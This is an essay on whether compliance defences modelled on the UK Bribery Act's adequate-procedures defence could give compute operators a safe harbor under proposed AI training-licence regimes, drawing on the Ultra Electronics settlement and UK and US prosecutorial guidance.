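# Adequate-procedures defences as a model for compute operators' safe harbors

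## Compute operators, AI licences and the idea of a compliance defence

A compliance defence frees a firm from liability if it proves it had a sufficient prevention programme when an offence happened. The best-known example is in the UK Bribery Act 2010, under which a company is liable for bribes its agents pay on its behalf unless it proves it had "adequate procedures" to stop them. British legislators later applied versions of this rule to tax evasion and fraud. The state holds firms liable for wrongdoing their managers may never have known about, and in return it excuses those that made a serious effort to prevent it.

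Some researchers and a few politicians want governments to license advanced AI, and several of the plans for licensing large training runs rely on the firms that run the chips. If those firms must turn away unlicensed customers, legislators have to decide how to treat a firm that checks its customers but mistakenly accepts an unlicensed one, and a compliance defence is one option.

### Compute operators and AI licences

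Training an AI model takes a very large number of arithmetic operations, called floating-point operations (FLOP), on specialised chips. Researchers measure the size of a training run by its total FLOP. A compute operator is a firm that runs data centres or rents out the chips on which developers train and run AI models.

Papers on the subject use terms other than "compute operator" and define them differently. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) use "compute providers" for firms that make computing resources available for AI development and deployment, including companies such as Meta that mostly supply themselves. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) define a provider as any entity that gives access to computing power and infrastructure, in most cases a cloud company. *Mechanisms to Verify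 International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses "data center operator" for whoever is responsible for a physical space that houses compute. A reseller that owns no building fits Egan and Heim's definition but not the one based on physical space, so the choice of definition can determine which firm in a chain of contracts has to do the checking.

An AI licence is an official permission, under a proposed national or international regime, to carry out a large training run. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. The United States and China would lead the agreement. It would require no approval for runs below 10^22 FLOP, require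 approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and ban larger runs. These limits are low, since Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already public when they wrote, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

Other proposals also require permission but administer it differently. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) envisages national regimes that approve frontier runs in advance and audit data centres. An international agency modelled on the IAEA would harmonise and monitor these regimes. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the licence is a cryptographic key that the chips need before they can start a very large run. A developer would get the key after passing an audit, the key could expire, and several governments might have to sign it. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025),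 a central authority issues time-limited licences to hardware operators, whose chips stop working after a fixed number of operations.

Who holds the licence matters a good deal for liability. An operator that exceeds its own licence has itself broken the rules. When the developer holds the licence, the operator is policing a customer's compliance, and only then does the problem of liability for a customer's conduct fully arise.

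No international AI licensing regime exists. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement is missing. National law is also unfinished. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals before the US Congress. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. That approval would apply to release, but an operator's refusal would matter most earlier, when the developer wants chips for training.

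The case for putting the duty on operators is that there are few of them and they keep control of their chips while customers use them. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and Heim and colleagues point out that far fewer firms can supply them than there are banks already checking customers for money laundering. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* notes that an operator can meter each customer's compute use, because it bills for it, and can cut a customer off at any stage. A manufacturer that exports chips can do neither after delivery. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that regulation could bar operators from supplying compute for training above a threshold until the developer proves that it has taken the required steps, such as obtaining the relevant approvals. They compare the role to that of airlines, which must verify passengers'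 identities and in some cases deny boarding.

The airline comparison works less well for companies that train models in their own data centres. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover internal use, so that no company can escape them by having no "customer". But a firm that is both operator and developer can hardly deceive itself, so a defence built on customer checks is of little use to it. The harder cases involve a user the operator doesn't know, often at the end of a chain of intermediaries.

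### A running example

Suppose a country makes it an offence to train a model with more than 10^24 operations without an AI licence, and orders operators to refuse anyone who lacks one. An operator rents 4,000 chips for six weeks to a reseller, a firm that buys computing time in bulk and sells it on. The reseller sells all of that time to one customer.

Before the chips go live, the operator obtains, through the reseller, the customer's certificate of incorporation, the names of its directors and owners, and a signed statement of how it will use the chips. In the statement, the customer declares that it will serve an existing model to paying users, a use that needs no licence. The operator checks the names against company registers and sanctions lists and finds no problems. The customer then trains a new model without ever having applied for a licence.

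A chip like Nvidia's H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and a well-run training job might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, the 4,000 chips would together perform about 1.6 × 10^18 operations a second and cross the legal threshold in about a week. By the end of the rental they would have performed nearly 6 × 10^24 operations, slightly more than Scher and colleagues estimate were used to train gpt-oss-120B, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download. The breach was therefore substantial, and it went on for about five weeks after the customer passed the limit.

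Egan and Heim warn that operators will find it hard to verify a customer's stated purpose, since training a model and serving one can both use chips intensively, and some cloud companies sell services designed to prevent the company from seeing its customers' data. They suggest looking at the type of cluster, how its chips are networked and the hours of use, which tend to differ with the purpose. Heim and colleagues are more hopeful, and think the data operators already collect would probably be enough to distinguish training from serving. In the example, the operator held such data for billing, but nobody looked at it for any other reason.

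In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it will use the service for. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *The long arm of US AI regulation reaches through the cloud*, the scheme would have bound American providers and, through them, their resellers around the world.

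### Four bases of liability

Whether the operator needs any relief depends on what the law requires an accuser to prove.

Under strict liability, the authority has to prove only that the unlicensed run took place on the operator's chips. The operator is liable regardless of how careful it was or what it knew.

**Negligence** means failing to take the care a reasonable operator would have taken, and the accuser has to prove that failure. Under this standard, the file of checked papers is relevant to whether the operator is liable. The operator would argue that it did what others in the trade do, and the authority would reply that a reasonable operator renting out 4,000 chips would check its own meters.

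**Knowledge** is a narrower basis, on which the operator is liable only if it knew what the customer was doing. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access to advanced chips contains such a test. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge", at the time of the transaction, that the chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing chip controls, as the Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

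A knowledge test can reward a firm for not asking questions. Lawyers try to close this gap by treating deliberate avoidance of the facts as a form of knowledge, but the dispute is then about what somebody was thinking. Congress had such a dispute in December 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers that he had been unaware of any diversion of the company's chips to China through a customer called Megaspeed. Representative Brian Mast accused him of "very willful blindness", Hashim and colleagues report. Huang maintains that Nvidia complied with export controls. In the running example, the operator held a signed statement of lawful use, so it would probably escape liability unless the usage data pointed so clearly to misuse that ignoring them looked deliberate.

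The remaining basis is **liability for another's act**. Employers have long been liable for what their employees do at work. A failure-to-prevent offence extends this principle by making the firm liable when a person connected to it commits a listed crime for its benefit, whether or not management knew. Under the UK Bribery Act, that person must be an "associated person", someone who performs services for or on behalf of the firm. The reseller might qualify, since it finds buyers for the operator's chips. The customer almost certainly would not, because it receives services from the operator rather than performing them. Legislators adapting the offence for compute would have to define a new connection between the firm and the offender.

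A compliance defence makes sense alongside strict liability or liability for another's act, where an operator can be liable without being at fault. It adds almost nothing where the prosecutor or claimant must already prove negligence or knowledge. Strict liability with a compliance defence can resemble negligence, since the court hears much the same evidence about the operator's procedures, but the burden of proof differs. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the operator wins a negligence case but loses a case in which it must prove its defence.

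### Four forms of relief

Defences, safe harbors and fine reductions differ in who judges the firm's programme and when. People often use "defence" and "safe harbor" interchangeably, and sometimes apply both terms to arrangements that only reduce a fine. The table shows the usual pattern, but particular statutes depart from it.

| Form of relief | Who decides | When | Who carries the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
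| Full defence | A court | At trial, after the offence | The firm proves that its programme met the standard |
| Safe harbor | A legislator or regulator sets the conditions; a court or regulator applies them | Conditions before the offence, application after it | Usually the firm proves that it met each condition |
| Compliance credit | A prosecutor, then a sentencing judge | After the offence, at charging or sentencing | No formal burden at charging, but the firm has to persuade |
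| Exemption granted in advance | A regulator | Before the firm does the business | The applicant satisfies the regulator; later the regulator must show a breach of the terms |

A compliance defence is a full defence, meaning that it removes all liability, and it rests on the firm's prevention programme. The programme must usually meet a broad standard such as "adequate" or "reasonable". In the running example, a court would have to decide with hindsight whether checking papers was enough for an operator that also had usage data and left them unread. Reasonable judges could differ, and any doubt counts against the operator. If the defence fails, the operator's efforts do not help it, at least on the question of guilt.

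A safe harbor is a set of conditions, stated in advance, that protects a firm from a given liability if the firm meets them. Suppose regulations require operators to identify the customer, verify its owners, screen the names and obtain a written statement of purpose. An operator that does all four is protected, even if a glance at the usage meters would have revealed a training run. If the regulations also require a weekly review of usage data, the same operator is liable, without any debate about what was reasonable. The people who write the list therefore largely decide such cases in advance. This gives operators certainty, but it gives the same certainty to a customer who wants to know which checks to prepare for.

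With compliance credit, the operator stays liable but receives a milder charge or a lower penalty because of its programme. A prosecutor might also offer a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), a settlement that suspends the charge while the firm pays, reforms and reports. The operator in the example would presumably get some credit for its checks, but less than it hoped for because of the meters. That seems fair for a middling programme, and an all-or-nothing defence cannot deliver it. However, the operator cannot reliably predict how much credit its compliance spending will earn.

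Under an exemption granted in advance, the operator shows its procedures to a regulator before renting out any chips, and the regulator agrees not to hold it liable for rentals that follow them. American export law has a partial parallel. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China and Macau of Nvidia's H200 chip, its equivalents and less advanced chips. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists conditions including that the recipient rigorously vet its own customers so that no barred party gains remote access. This is permission to export and gives nobody immunity, but here too the government reviews the customer checks before the chips are shipped.

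In the example, an operator with such an exemption would be protected if it had followed the approved procedures and the approval covered sales through resellers. If the approval covered only direct customers, the exemption would not apply to the sale through the reseller, however good the papers were. The regulator could also have asked about the usage data before any training began. To do that, it would need staff who understand data centres, and it would have to revisit its approvals as customers learned to get round them.

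The operator's position rests on a folder of genuine documents about a customer that lied. This raises the questions of whether a compliance defence leads firms to prevent offences or mostly to assemble such folders, and whether it fits the compute industry at all. Britain designed its defence for companies whose own agents pay bribes, while an operator's trouble comes from a customer it may never have met, doing work it may not be able to see.

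## The UK defence of adequate procedures

Before the Bribery Act, British prosecutors could convict a company of bribery only by proving that someone who directed it was personally guilty. Lawyers call this the identification principle. It works reasonably well against a small firm whose owner controls all its spending, but badly against a multinational whose directors are far removed from the agent who pays the bribe. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Hansard's *Grand Committee* (2021), the Liberal Democrat peer Baroness Bowles called finding a guilty "directing mind" in large firms "tantamount to impossible". She quoted the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, as warning that the principle could encourage companies to devolve decisions in order to protect their directors.

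Section 7 of the Act left that principle alone and added a new offence beside it, which needs no guilty director.

### What the prosecution must prove

Under the Bribery Act 2010, a "relevant commercial organisation" is guilty of an offence if a person associated with it bribes someone to win or keep business, or a business advantage, for the organisation.

The organisation can be any company or partnership formed in the UK, wherever it trades, or one formed elsewhere that carries on at least part of its business in the UK. The bribe can take place anywhere, and the person who pays it needs no connection with the UK. A French manufacturer with a sales office in Manchester could face trial in England over a bribe its agent paid in Peru. The Ministry of Justice (2011) wrote in its guidance for companies, *The Bribery Act 2010*, that it would not expect a London stock-market listing or ownership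 of a British subsidiary, by itself, to count as carrying on business in the UK. The offence also covers charities that engage in commercial activities.

Under section 8, an associated person is anyone who performs services for the company, in whatever capacity. Agents and subsidiaries can qualify, and a court presumes that an employee does unless the company shows otherwise. The court looks at all the circumstances, not only at the contract. A supplier that only sells goods to the company probably does not qualify, but one that also performs services may.

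It is harder to decide whom a subcontractor performs services for when it sits further down a chain of contracts. The Ministry thinks that a subcontractor's subcontractor probably performs services for the firm that hired it, and not for the company at the top, which may not know the subcontractor exists. The Ministry advises companies to vet their direct contractors, write anti-bribery terms into those contracts, and ask each contractor to do the same with the next firm down.

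The briber must also intend to benefit the company, and an indirect benefit is not enough. If a subsidiary's salesman pays a bribe to win a contract for the subsidiary, the parent may receive a larger dividend, but the Ministry would not treat that as proof that he was acting for the parent. Finally, the prosecution must prove the bribe beyond reasonable doubt, although it need not have convicted or even charged the person who paid it.

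Once the prosecution has proved these things, the company is guilty unless it proves that it "had in place adequate procedures designed to prevent" associated persons from bribing. The standard is the balance of probabilities, so the company must persuade the jury that its procedures were more likely than not adequate. If it is convicted, the fine has no upper limit, as the trade magazine StrategicRISK noted in *Government publishes guidance on adequate procedures, hospitality, facilitation payments and enforcement*.

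### How procedures can be adequate and still fail

A bribe does not by itself prove that a company's procedures were inadequate. Red Lion Chambers (2021), a group of London barristers, argue this from the wording of the Act. The defence matters only after an associated person has paid a bribe, so if the bribe settled the question, no company could ever use the defence and Parliament would have written it for nothing. The Ministry of Justice gives a policy reason. It accepts that no prevention regime can stop bribery at all times, and it did not want the full force of the criminal law to fall on a well-run company after an isolated incident. It also wanted to give companies a reason to set up procedures.

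The company therefore has to prove that its procedures were adequate before the bribe took place. Suppose two companies each have a salesman who bribes a customs officer to release the company's goods. At the first, two managers must approve every agent's fee and an auditor checks a sample each year, but the salesman pays the officer in cash from his own savings and tells nobody. At the second, the salesman can hire agents and approve their fees himself, and he disguises the bribe as a consultancy fee. Both companies failed to prevent a bribe, but only the second lacked a control that almost anyone would have recommended beforehand. The first has a respectable defence, though nobody can be confident how a jury would receive it.

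The defence is vulnerable to hindsight, because after a bribe it is nearly always possible to name the control that would have stopped it. The Ministry expects a court to concentrate on the procedures aimed at the associated person who paid the bribe, so excellent rules on hospitality do little to help a company whose agent abroad paid it. Red Lion Chambers add that, on one view, the word "adequate" invites an after-the-fact judgement more than "reasonable in all the circumstances" would. The law firm CMS observes that in some cases the authorities have deemed even substantial and sophisticated controls inadequate because bribery got through a gap in them. However, the record behind that observation consists largely of settlements, in which the company had stopped arguing, so it is better evidence of what companies are willing to concede than of what a court would decide.

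### The six principles and their legal weight

Section 9 obliges the government to publish guidance on procedures that companies can adopt. The Ministry of Justice organised its guidance around six principles.

| Principle | One measure the Ministry suggests |
|---|---|
| Proportionate procedures | Allow enough time in shipping schedules for staff to resist an inspector's demand for an improper "fee" |
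| Top-level commitment | Issue a statement from senior management that includes the consequences for employees who break the policy |
| Risk assessment | Reassess the risks when the company enters a part of the world where it has not worked before |
| Due diligence | Ask a prospective agent for the background and experience of its key people, then follow up references |
| Communication, including training | Give staff and outsiders a secure and confidential way to raise concerns |
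| Monitoring and review | Review the procedures after a bribery incident or a change of government in a country where the company operates |

Proportionality applies to all six principles. A very small business may be able to rely on occasional spoken briefings, while a large one probably needs written communication. A company buying information technology services may need few checks on the supplier, but one choosing an intermediary to help it enter a foreign market needs many. The Ministry accepts that a company needs no procedures for its relationship with an associated person if it properly assesses that the person presents no risk of bribery.

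The guidance has limited legal force. Section 9 does not tell courts what weight to give it. The Ministry wrote that only a court can decide whether procedures were adequate, based on the facts of the case. It added that departing from the guidance's suggestions does not in itself create a presumption against a company. Following them does not guarantee that a court will find the company's procedures adequate either. The shipping measure in the table comes from case studies appended to the guidance, which the Ministry said are not conclusive evidence that procedures are adequate or inadequate. Outside certification of anti-bribery systems may be useful, but the Ministry warned that it may not make the procedures "adequate" for the purposes of section 7.

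A House of Lords committee that reviewed the Act in 2019 wanted firmer guidance for small and medium-sized businesses, with examples of procedures "likely to provide a good defence". The government refused, arguing in the Ministry of Justice's *Government response to the House of Lords Select Committee* (2019) that businesses vary too much and that it would be wrong for ministers or prosecutors to suggest procedures in such terms. It said companies should consult lawyers and compliance professionals, or their trade bodies if they are small. The committee also said that the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), the agency that investigates and prosecutes the most serious bribery in most of the UK, should not revive its former practice of advising companies on whether their individual plans were lawful. The government acknowledged this point and directed companies elsewhere for tailored advice.

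British policymakers considered and rejected both a list of sufficient measures and a form of advance advice. Their reason makes sense for an offence that applies to both arms manufacturers and charities, but it would be weaker for an offence confined to one industry, where companies face similar risks and a regulator could describe good practice in some detail.

### "Adequate" and "reasonable"

Parliament has since used the same model twice. The Criminal Finances Act 2017 created offences of failing to prevent the facilitation of tax evasion, and the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 created an offence of failing to prevent fraud. The defences in both Acts refer to "reasonable" rather than "adequate" procedures.

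*Failure to prevent offences*, by the law firm DWF, quotes the defence to the tax offence. A company has a defence if it proves either that it had the prevention procedures that it was "reasonable in all the circumstances" to expect of it, or that it was not reasonable to expect it to have any. The same two defences apply to the fraud offence.

The Bribery Act, unlike the later Acts, has no defence for companies with no procedures. On its wording, a company must have had some procedures in place before a court can find them adequate. The Ministry's concession about riskless relationships partly fills this gap, but it depends on a proper risk assessment, which is itself a procedure. Under the later Acts, a company that did nothing could in principle still be acquitted if the offence was so remote from its ordinary business that no sensible manager would have prepared for it.

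Few companies seem likely to succeed this way. By the time a court hears the argument, the supposedly remote offence has happened, and a company that never examined its risks will struggle to show that they were negligible. In its *SFO Guidance on Evaluating a Corporate Compliance Programme*, the Serious Fraud Office (2025) acknowledges the route but also writes that organisations of any size "can be expected to have at least some compliance arrangements". The two statements are just about compatible, and they suggest that prosecutors will start out sceptical of a company that has no compliance arrangements.

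Otherwise the guidance for the two defences is very similar. The Home Office's guidance on fraud uses the same six principles with a few additions. For example, it adds that directors should reject profit based on or assisted by fraud, and that companies should learn from investigations and whistleblowing when they review their procedures.

People have disagreed about whether "adequate" is a stricter standard than "reasonable in all circumstances". Baroness Bowles recalled that when Parliament debated the Bribery Bill, its members chose "adequate" as the lower standard because they thought "reasonable in all circumstances" was too high. She said that in ordinary English, calling a speech "adequate" is not much of a compliment. Others later argued that "adequate" is stricter, because procedures that failed to stop a bribe must have been inadequate. On this reading, a company could have behaved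 entirely reasonably and still be guilty.

The Lords committee held 23 sessions of oral evidence and received 61 written submissions, according to *Bribery Act 2010 "an exemplary piece of legislation", say Lords Committee*, a notice from UK Parliament (2019). The committee concluded that "adequate" means the same as "reasonable in all the circumstances". It saw no need for Parliament to amend section 7, but said the Ministry should revise its guidance to make clear that "adequate" is not a stricter standard. For any future offence, it preferred "reasonable" because that word expresses the intended meaning more clearly.

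The Ministry of Justice replied that it was "very unlikely" that a company with reasonable procedures would be unable to use the section 7 defence, and that nobody had reported problems with the wording of either Act. It did not commit to revising the guidance. The absence of reported problems is not very reassuring, because few companies had argued about the wording before a judge. Baroness Bowles was reassured by a senior judge's remark that he would have treated the two phrases as meaning the same, but she still wanted clarification. A judge in a contested case may well agree with the committee, but until one does, legislators copying the model have good reason to write "reasonable" and avoid the argument.

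### Skansen, and the shortage of verdicts

Hogan Lovells' *Delusions of adequacy* (2018) identifies R v Skansen Interiors Limited as the first contested case on adequate procedures. It came almost seven years after the Act entered into force in July 2011. Skansen, a small refurbishment contractor, argued in essence that a company of its size did not need elaborate anti-bribery controls. In February 2018 the jury rejected the defence and convicted the company.

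Companies designing their procedures can learn very little from the Skansen verdict. Juries do not give reasons, so nobody knows whether the jurors thought Skansen should have had a written bribery policy, better control of payments or something else. By the time of the trial, the company was dormant and had no assets, and the judge gave it an absolute discharge, which is a conviction without punishment. As WealthBriefingAsia's *The Bribery Act 2010* explains, the case was therefore not going to reach the appeal courts, whose judges could have said what "adequate" means. The case does show that being small is not a defence in itself.

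No company appears to have been acquitted on the defence. WealthBriefingAsia reported during the Lords inquiry that Skansen was still the only contested case. In November 2025 the SFO told companies that there was no formal interpretation of "adequate" or "reasonable" procedures beyond the government's guidance. No tax or fraud case appears to have tested the meaning of "reasonable" at trial, and the fraud offence has been in force only since September 2025.

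No company is known to have won with the defence in 15 years. This may be because it is too hard to prove, or because the cases that would test it rarely reach a jury. Before charging a company, SFO prosecutors must consider whether they have enough evidence for a conviction, and the likelihood of a successful defence is an important factor. A company with a convincing programme should therefore drop out before trial, leaving no judgment to record it. Companies with weaker programmes also have reasons to avoid trial. Lord Gold, a Conservative peer who sat on the Lords committee, told the House that a conviction can bar a company from government contracts around the world and put its survival at risk. Because both kinds of company tend to avoid trial, the lack of acquittals is weak evidence of how good a programme has to be.

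Lord Gold also maintained that the offence had succeeded without many prosecutions, because it made chief executives and boards review their own businesses. He said some had stopped using third-party agents. He has worked with several companies that reached settlements, so he has seen more of this than most people, but those companies were already in serious trouble with prosecutors and may not be typical.

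### What settlements reward

Most of what the public knows about inadequate procedures comes from deferred prosecution agreements. Warlow (2026), in *SFO Announces Deferred Prosecution Agreement With Ultra Electronics*, counts 13 SFO agreements, for bribery and other economic crimes. A judge must find that each agreement is in the interests of justice and that its terms are fair, reasonable and proportionate. This is a real check, but the judge doesn't have to decide whether the company's defence would have succeeded. The company and the prosecutor write the facts together, and nobody in court has an interest in arguing that the procedures were adequate.

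The discounts in these cases have depended heavily on how the company behaved after the bribery or fraud came to light. A defendant who pleads guilty ordinarily gets a third off the fine. In the 2016 Sarclad case, Sir Brian Leveson, then one of the most senior judges in England, said that a company that made very early admissions could get half off, partly to encourage others to do the same. Rolls-Royce also got half off in 2017, even though it had not reported itself, because its later cooperation was "extraordinary". G4S got 40 per cent off in 2020 because its cooperation was incomplete at first. The Lords committee thought that companies that don't report themselves should normally get a smaller discount than those that do, however helpful they become later.

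A company that has discovered a bribe can thus estimate fairly well what it will gain by cooperating. It has much less evidence about whether a jury would find its procedures adequate, and this must push many companies towards settling.

### Ultra Electronics

The most recent agreement describes in unusual detail a programme that failed. Ultra Electronics Holdings is a British defence and aerospace company that employed about 4,150 to 4,850 people in the years at issue. On 1 May 2026 Mr Justice Hilliard (2026), in *Serious Fraud Office v Ultra Electronics Holdings*, approved an agreement covering three counts of failing to prevent bribery. Ultra agreed to pay a penalty of £10,083,150 and £4,804,831 towards the SFO's costs. It was the SFO's first such agreement in five years, according to *SFO secures £15 million bribery settlement with UK defence company Ultra Electronics* by the campaign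 group Spotlight on Corruption (2026).

One count concerned a technology contract for two airports in Oman, worth £150 million to £200 million. A joint venture in which Ultra held 70 per cent won the contract in 2011 and paid a local consultancy about £1.3 million in 2012. Ultra and the SFO agreed that one could properly infer that employees intended some or all of this money for an official. The other two counts concerned bids in Algeria in 2016 and 2017, one for an airport project and one for a government ministry's digital security system. For these bids, a senior executive arranged consultancy agreements that promised large fees to local agents and, in one case, to a former minister. Both Algerian bids failed, and Ultra lost £31.8 million on the Omani contract. The court heard no evidence from individuals and made no findings against any of them. The SFO charged no individuals, and some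 deny involvement.

Hilliard recorded Ultra's acceptance that its procedures had been inadequate. The defects are listed in the Serious Fraud Office's *Statement of Facts*, which both sides agreed, and not in the judgment. Ultra had one policy on bids, one on agents and two on joint ventures, and it gave some training. But it had no formal process for assessing bribery risk, including the particular risks of using agents and joint ventures in the countries where it was bidding. It did not introduce its policy on agents until 30 January 2012, almost seven months after the Bribery Act came into force and after it had won the Omani contract.

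Ultra's policy on agents required extensive checks only for those in "high" risk countries, which it defined as countries scoring 4 or less out of 10 on an index of perceived corruption published by Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation. Algeria scored 2.9 in 2011 and counted as high risk. In 2012 Transparency International began to score countries out of 100, and Algeria received 34. Ultra never changed its threshold, so the policy, taken literally, now treated a country as high risk only if it scored 4 or less out of 100. Algeria became a "low" risk country, and the agents on the Algerian bids did not have to go through the more extensive checks.

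Anyone at Ultra who had looked down the list of ratings would have seen something absurd, but for at least four years evidently nobody looked, or nobody who did acted on it. A reviewer who read only the policy would have found a sensible-looking rule with a reputable outside source and a clear cut-off. The error would not have mattered in Oman, whose score of 47 was above even a correctly converted threshold of 40. The failure there was cruder, because employees arranged for the money to go into an individual's personal bank account even though the agents policy was in force by the time of the payments.

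Ultra's control over bids was also weak. Under its policy, bid approval was a "key part" of internal controls, and each bid needed an authorised form. Investigators found no final form for the Omani bid and only an incomplete draft for the Algerian security system. For the Algerian airport, employees completed the form several months after the bid had gone in and wrote that no agent was to be appointed, although Ultra had already carried out limited due diligence on the agent's role. The company's training records were patchy too, and apparently remained so after the Bribery Act.

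Better procedures might not have caught everything. According to the statement, the senior executive sent some of the money to an Algerian agent from a personal bank account and some through a company the executive controlled, where Ultra's payment checks could not have detected it. But the agent was known within Ultra. In November 2016 the executive told him that his firm had not passed due-diligence checks required by the "legal department", and proposed cutting his fee from $4 million to $400,000. The agent was still working on the airport bid the following August. If the executive's message was accurate, the check correctly failed the agent's firm and the company kept working with him anyway. This is a fairly clear case of paper compliance, in which a programme exists in documents but does little to prevent violations.

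The programme had an odd effect on the settlement. The SFO cited its ineffectiveness as a reason to prosecute, and then cited its existence, together with Ultra's later reforms, as a reason to settle. It made no visible difference to the penalty. The SFO began with £6.79 million, its estimate of the profit that Ultra stood to make, and tripled it because Ultra's culpability was "high". Ultra had made some effort to prevent bribery, which counts as a sign of lesser culpability, but this did not outweigh the corruption of officials over a sustained period. A 45 per cent discount followed for Ultra's admissions and cooperation, and then a 10 per cent reduction because the offences overlapped:

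£6.79 million × 3 × 0.55 × 0.9 ≈ £10.08 million

The discount for admissions and cooperation alone was worth about £9.2 million. It would have been larger if Ultra had not waited until July 2022 to tell the SFO about Oman, more than four years after reporting itself over Algeria. Hilliard also gave particular weight to Ultra's new owners and managers, which made it "effectively a different entity" from the one that committed the offences. Ultra must send the SFO annual reports on its anti-bribery programme for the next three years.

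### How prosecutors look behind policies

Because there have been so few trials, the Serious Fraud Office's own assessment of a company's compliance programme is usually the one that matters most. Its guidance of 26 November 2025 describes six situations in which it may need to evaluate a programme, including the decision to charge, the terms of a settlement, the two procedures defences and sentencing.

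The relevant date for assessing the programme depends on the purpose. For either defence, only what the company had in place when the offence happened counts. When prosecutors consider settling, they also look at the programme at the time of the company's report and at the time of the agreement, so a company that had no programme when the offence happened can still improve its position. Ultra's reforms after 2022 could therefore help it to obtain an agreement, but they could not have provided a defence for Oman in 2012 or Algeria in 2016.

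The SFO insists that a programme must be more than a "paper exercise", because many organisations have policies and this alone does not make a programme effective. Its prosecutors will try to find out how the policies affect conduct. They can ask for voluntary disclosure, compel the company to produce documents, interview witnesses and question suspects. They also refer companies with American connections to the US Justice Department's criteria, which include whether a programme works in practice. No fixed set of answers guarantees a favourable result, and isolated failures do not necessarily mean that a programme is ineffective.

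One example in the guidance is more useful than the general statements. The SFO wants to see an approval process and a system for checking that people actually obtain the approvals, such as a periodic audit. Ultra had an approval process for its bids, but a modest audit of the approval forms would have revealed that one was missing, one was unfinished and one was months late. The auditor would not have needed to detect a bribe to find these problems.

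This is a prosecutor's account of its own method and does not bind a jury. The SFO also does not say how many missed approvals turn an isolated failure into an ineffective programme. Companies can still learn from the account what sort of evidence to keep. The SFO treats the activities and outcomes that result from a policy as evidence of whether the policy works, so records of agents the company turned away or payments it stopped should help a defence more than another signed copy of the code of conduct.

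## Compliance credit in the United States

American federal law has no general counterpart to the adequate-procedures defence. A company is criminally liable when an employee or other agent commits a crime within the scope of the job and intends, at least partly, to benefit the company. Prosecutors don't need to prove that a director was guilty, so they never had the difficulty that led Parliament to create the failure-to-prevent offence. They also don't need to show that the company's precautions were poor.

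United States v. Hilton Hotels (1972) shows how strictly US law can hold a company liable for an employee's acts. A hotel's purchasing agent in Portland, Oregon, threatened to stop buying from a supplier that had not contributed to a local association that promoted the city for conventions. The threat went against company policy, and the agent's managers had twice told him to stay out of the scheme. A federal appeals court upheld the company's conviction anyway. Under a British-style defence, a jury would at least have had to consider whether those instructions were enough.

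The rule covers agents, and the customer in the running example is not the operator's agent. But if the operator's account manager learned that the customer was training a model and kept quiet to protect the contract, and that silence was a crime, the operator would be guilty too, however good its compliance manual was.

A compliance programme can still help the company when prosecutors decide whether to charge it and when a judge sets the fine.

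### What prosecutors ask about a programme

The Justice Department told its prosecutors in 1999 to weigh a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to charge it. *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022), a 30-year review for the US Sentencing Commission, explains that a programme does not absolve the company but may lead prosecutors to defer the case or deal with it another way. Prosecutors consider the programme as it was at the time of the offence and as it is when they decide whether to charge, so improvements made after the offence count.

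The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) organises prosecutors' criteria around three questions: whether the programme is well designed, whether it has enough resources and authority to function, and whether it works in practice.

To judge a compliance program's design, prosecutors start with the company's risk assessment and check whether it focused its effort on the greatest risks. They look unfavorably on a company that polices minor matters closely but overlooks questionable payments to consultants or excessive discounts to resellers. They also examine the company's policies, training, confidential reporting line and checks on businesses it buys. If the company used an outside agent, they ask why it needed one, whether the agent did the work and whether the pay was proportionate.

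The question about resources and authority is harder to answer with documents. Prosecutors ask whether managers accepted more risk in pursuit of revenue, whether the company ever refused its compliance staff's requests for resources, and whether those staff ever stopped or changed a deal. They also look at bonuses and discipline and, under the 2024 version, compare the technology a company uses to find business with the technology it uses to detect misconduct. An operator whose billing department has detailed usage data that its compliance staff never see would do badly on this comparison.

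To judge whether the programme works in practice, prosecutors look at how the company discovered the offence, how well it investigated, and whether it found the root cause. They ask about earlier warnings, such as audit findings or complaints, and why nobody acted on them. They also ask whether the company tests and updates its controls. Such testing might have exposed Ultra's obsolete threshold for "high" risk countries.

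These are questions for an investigation, and the document assigns them no scores or weights, so two prosecutors could agree on every answer and still disagree about whether to bring charges.

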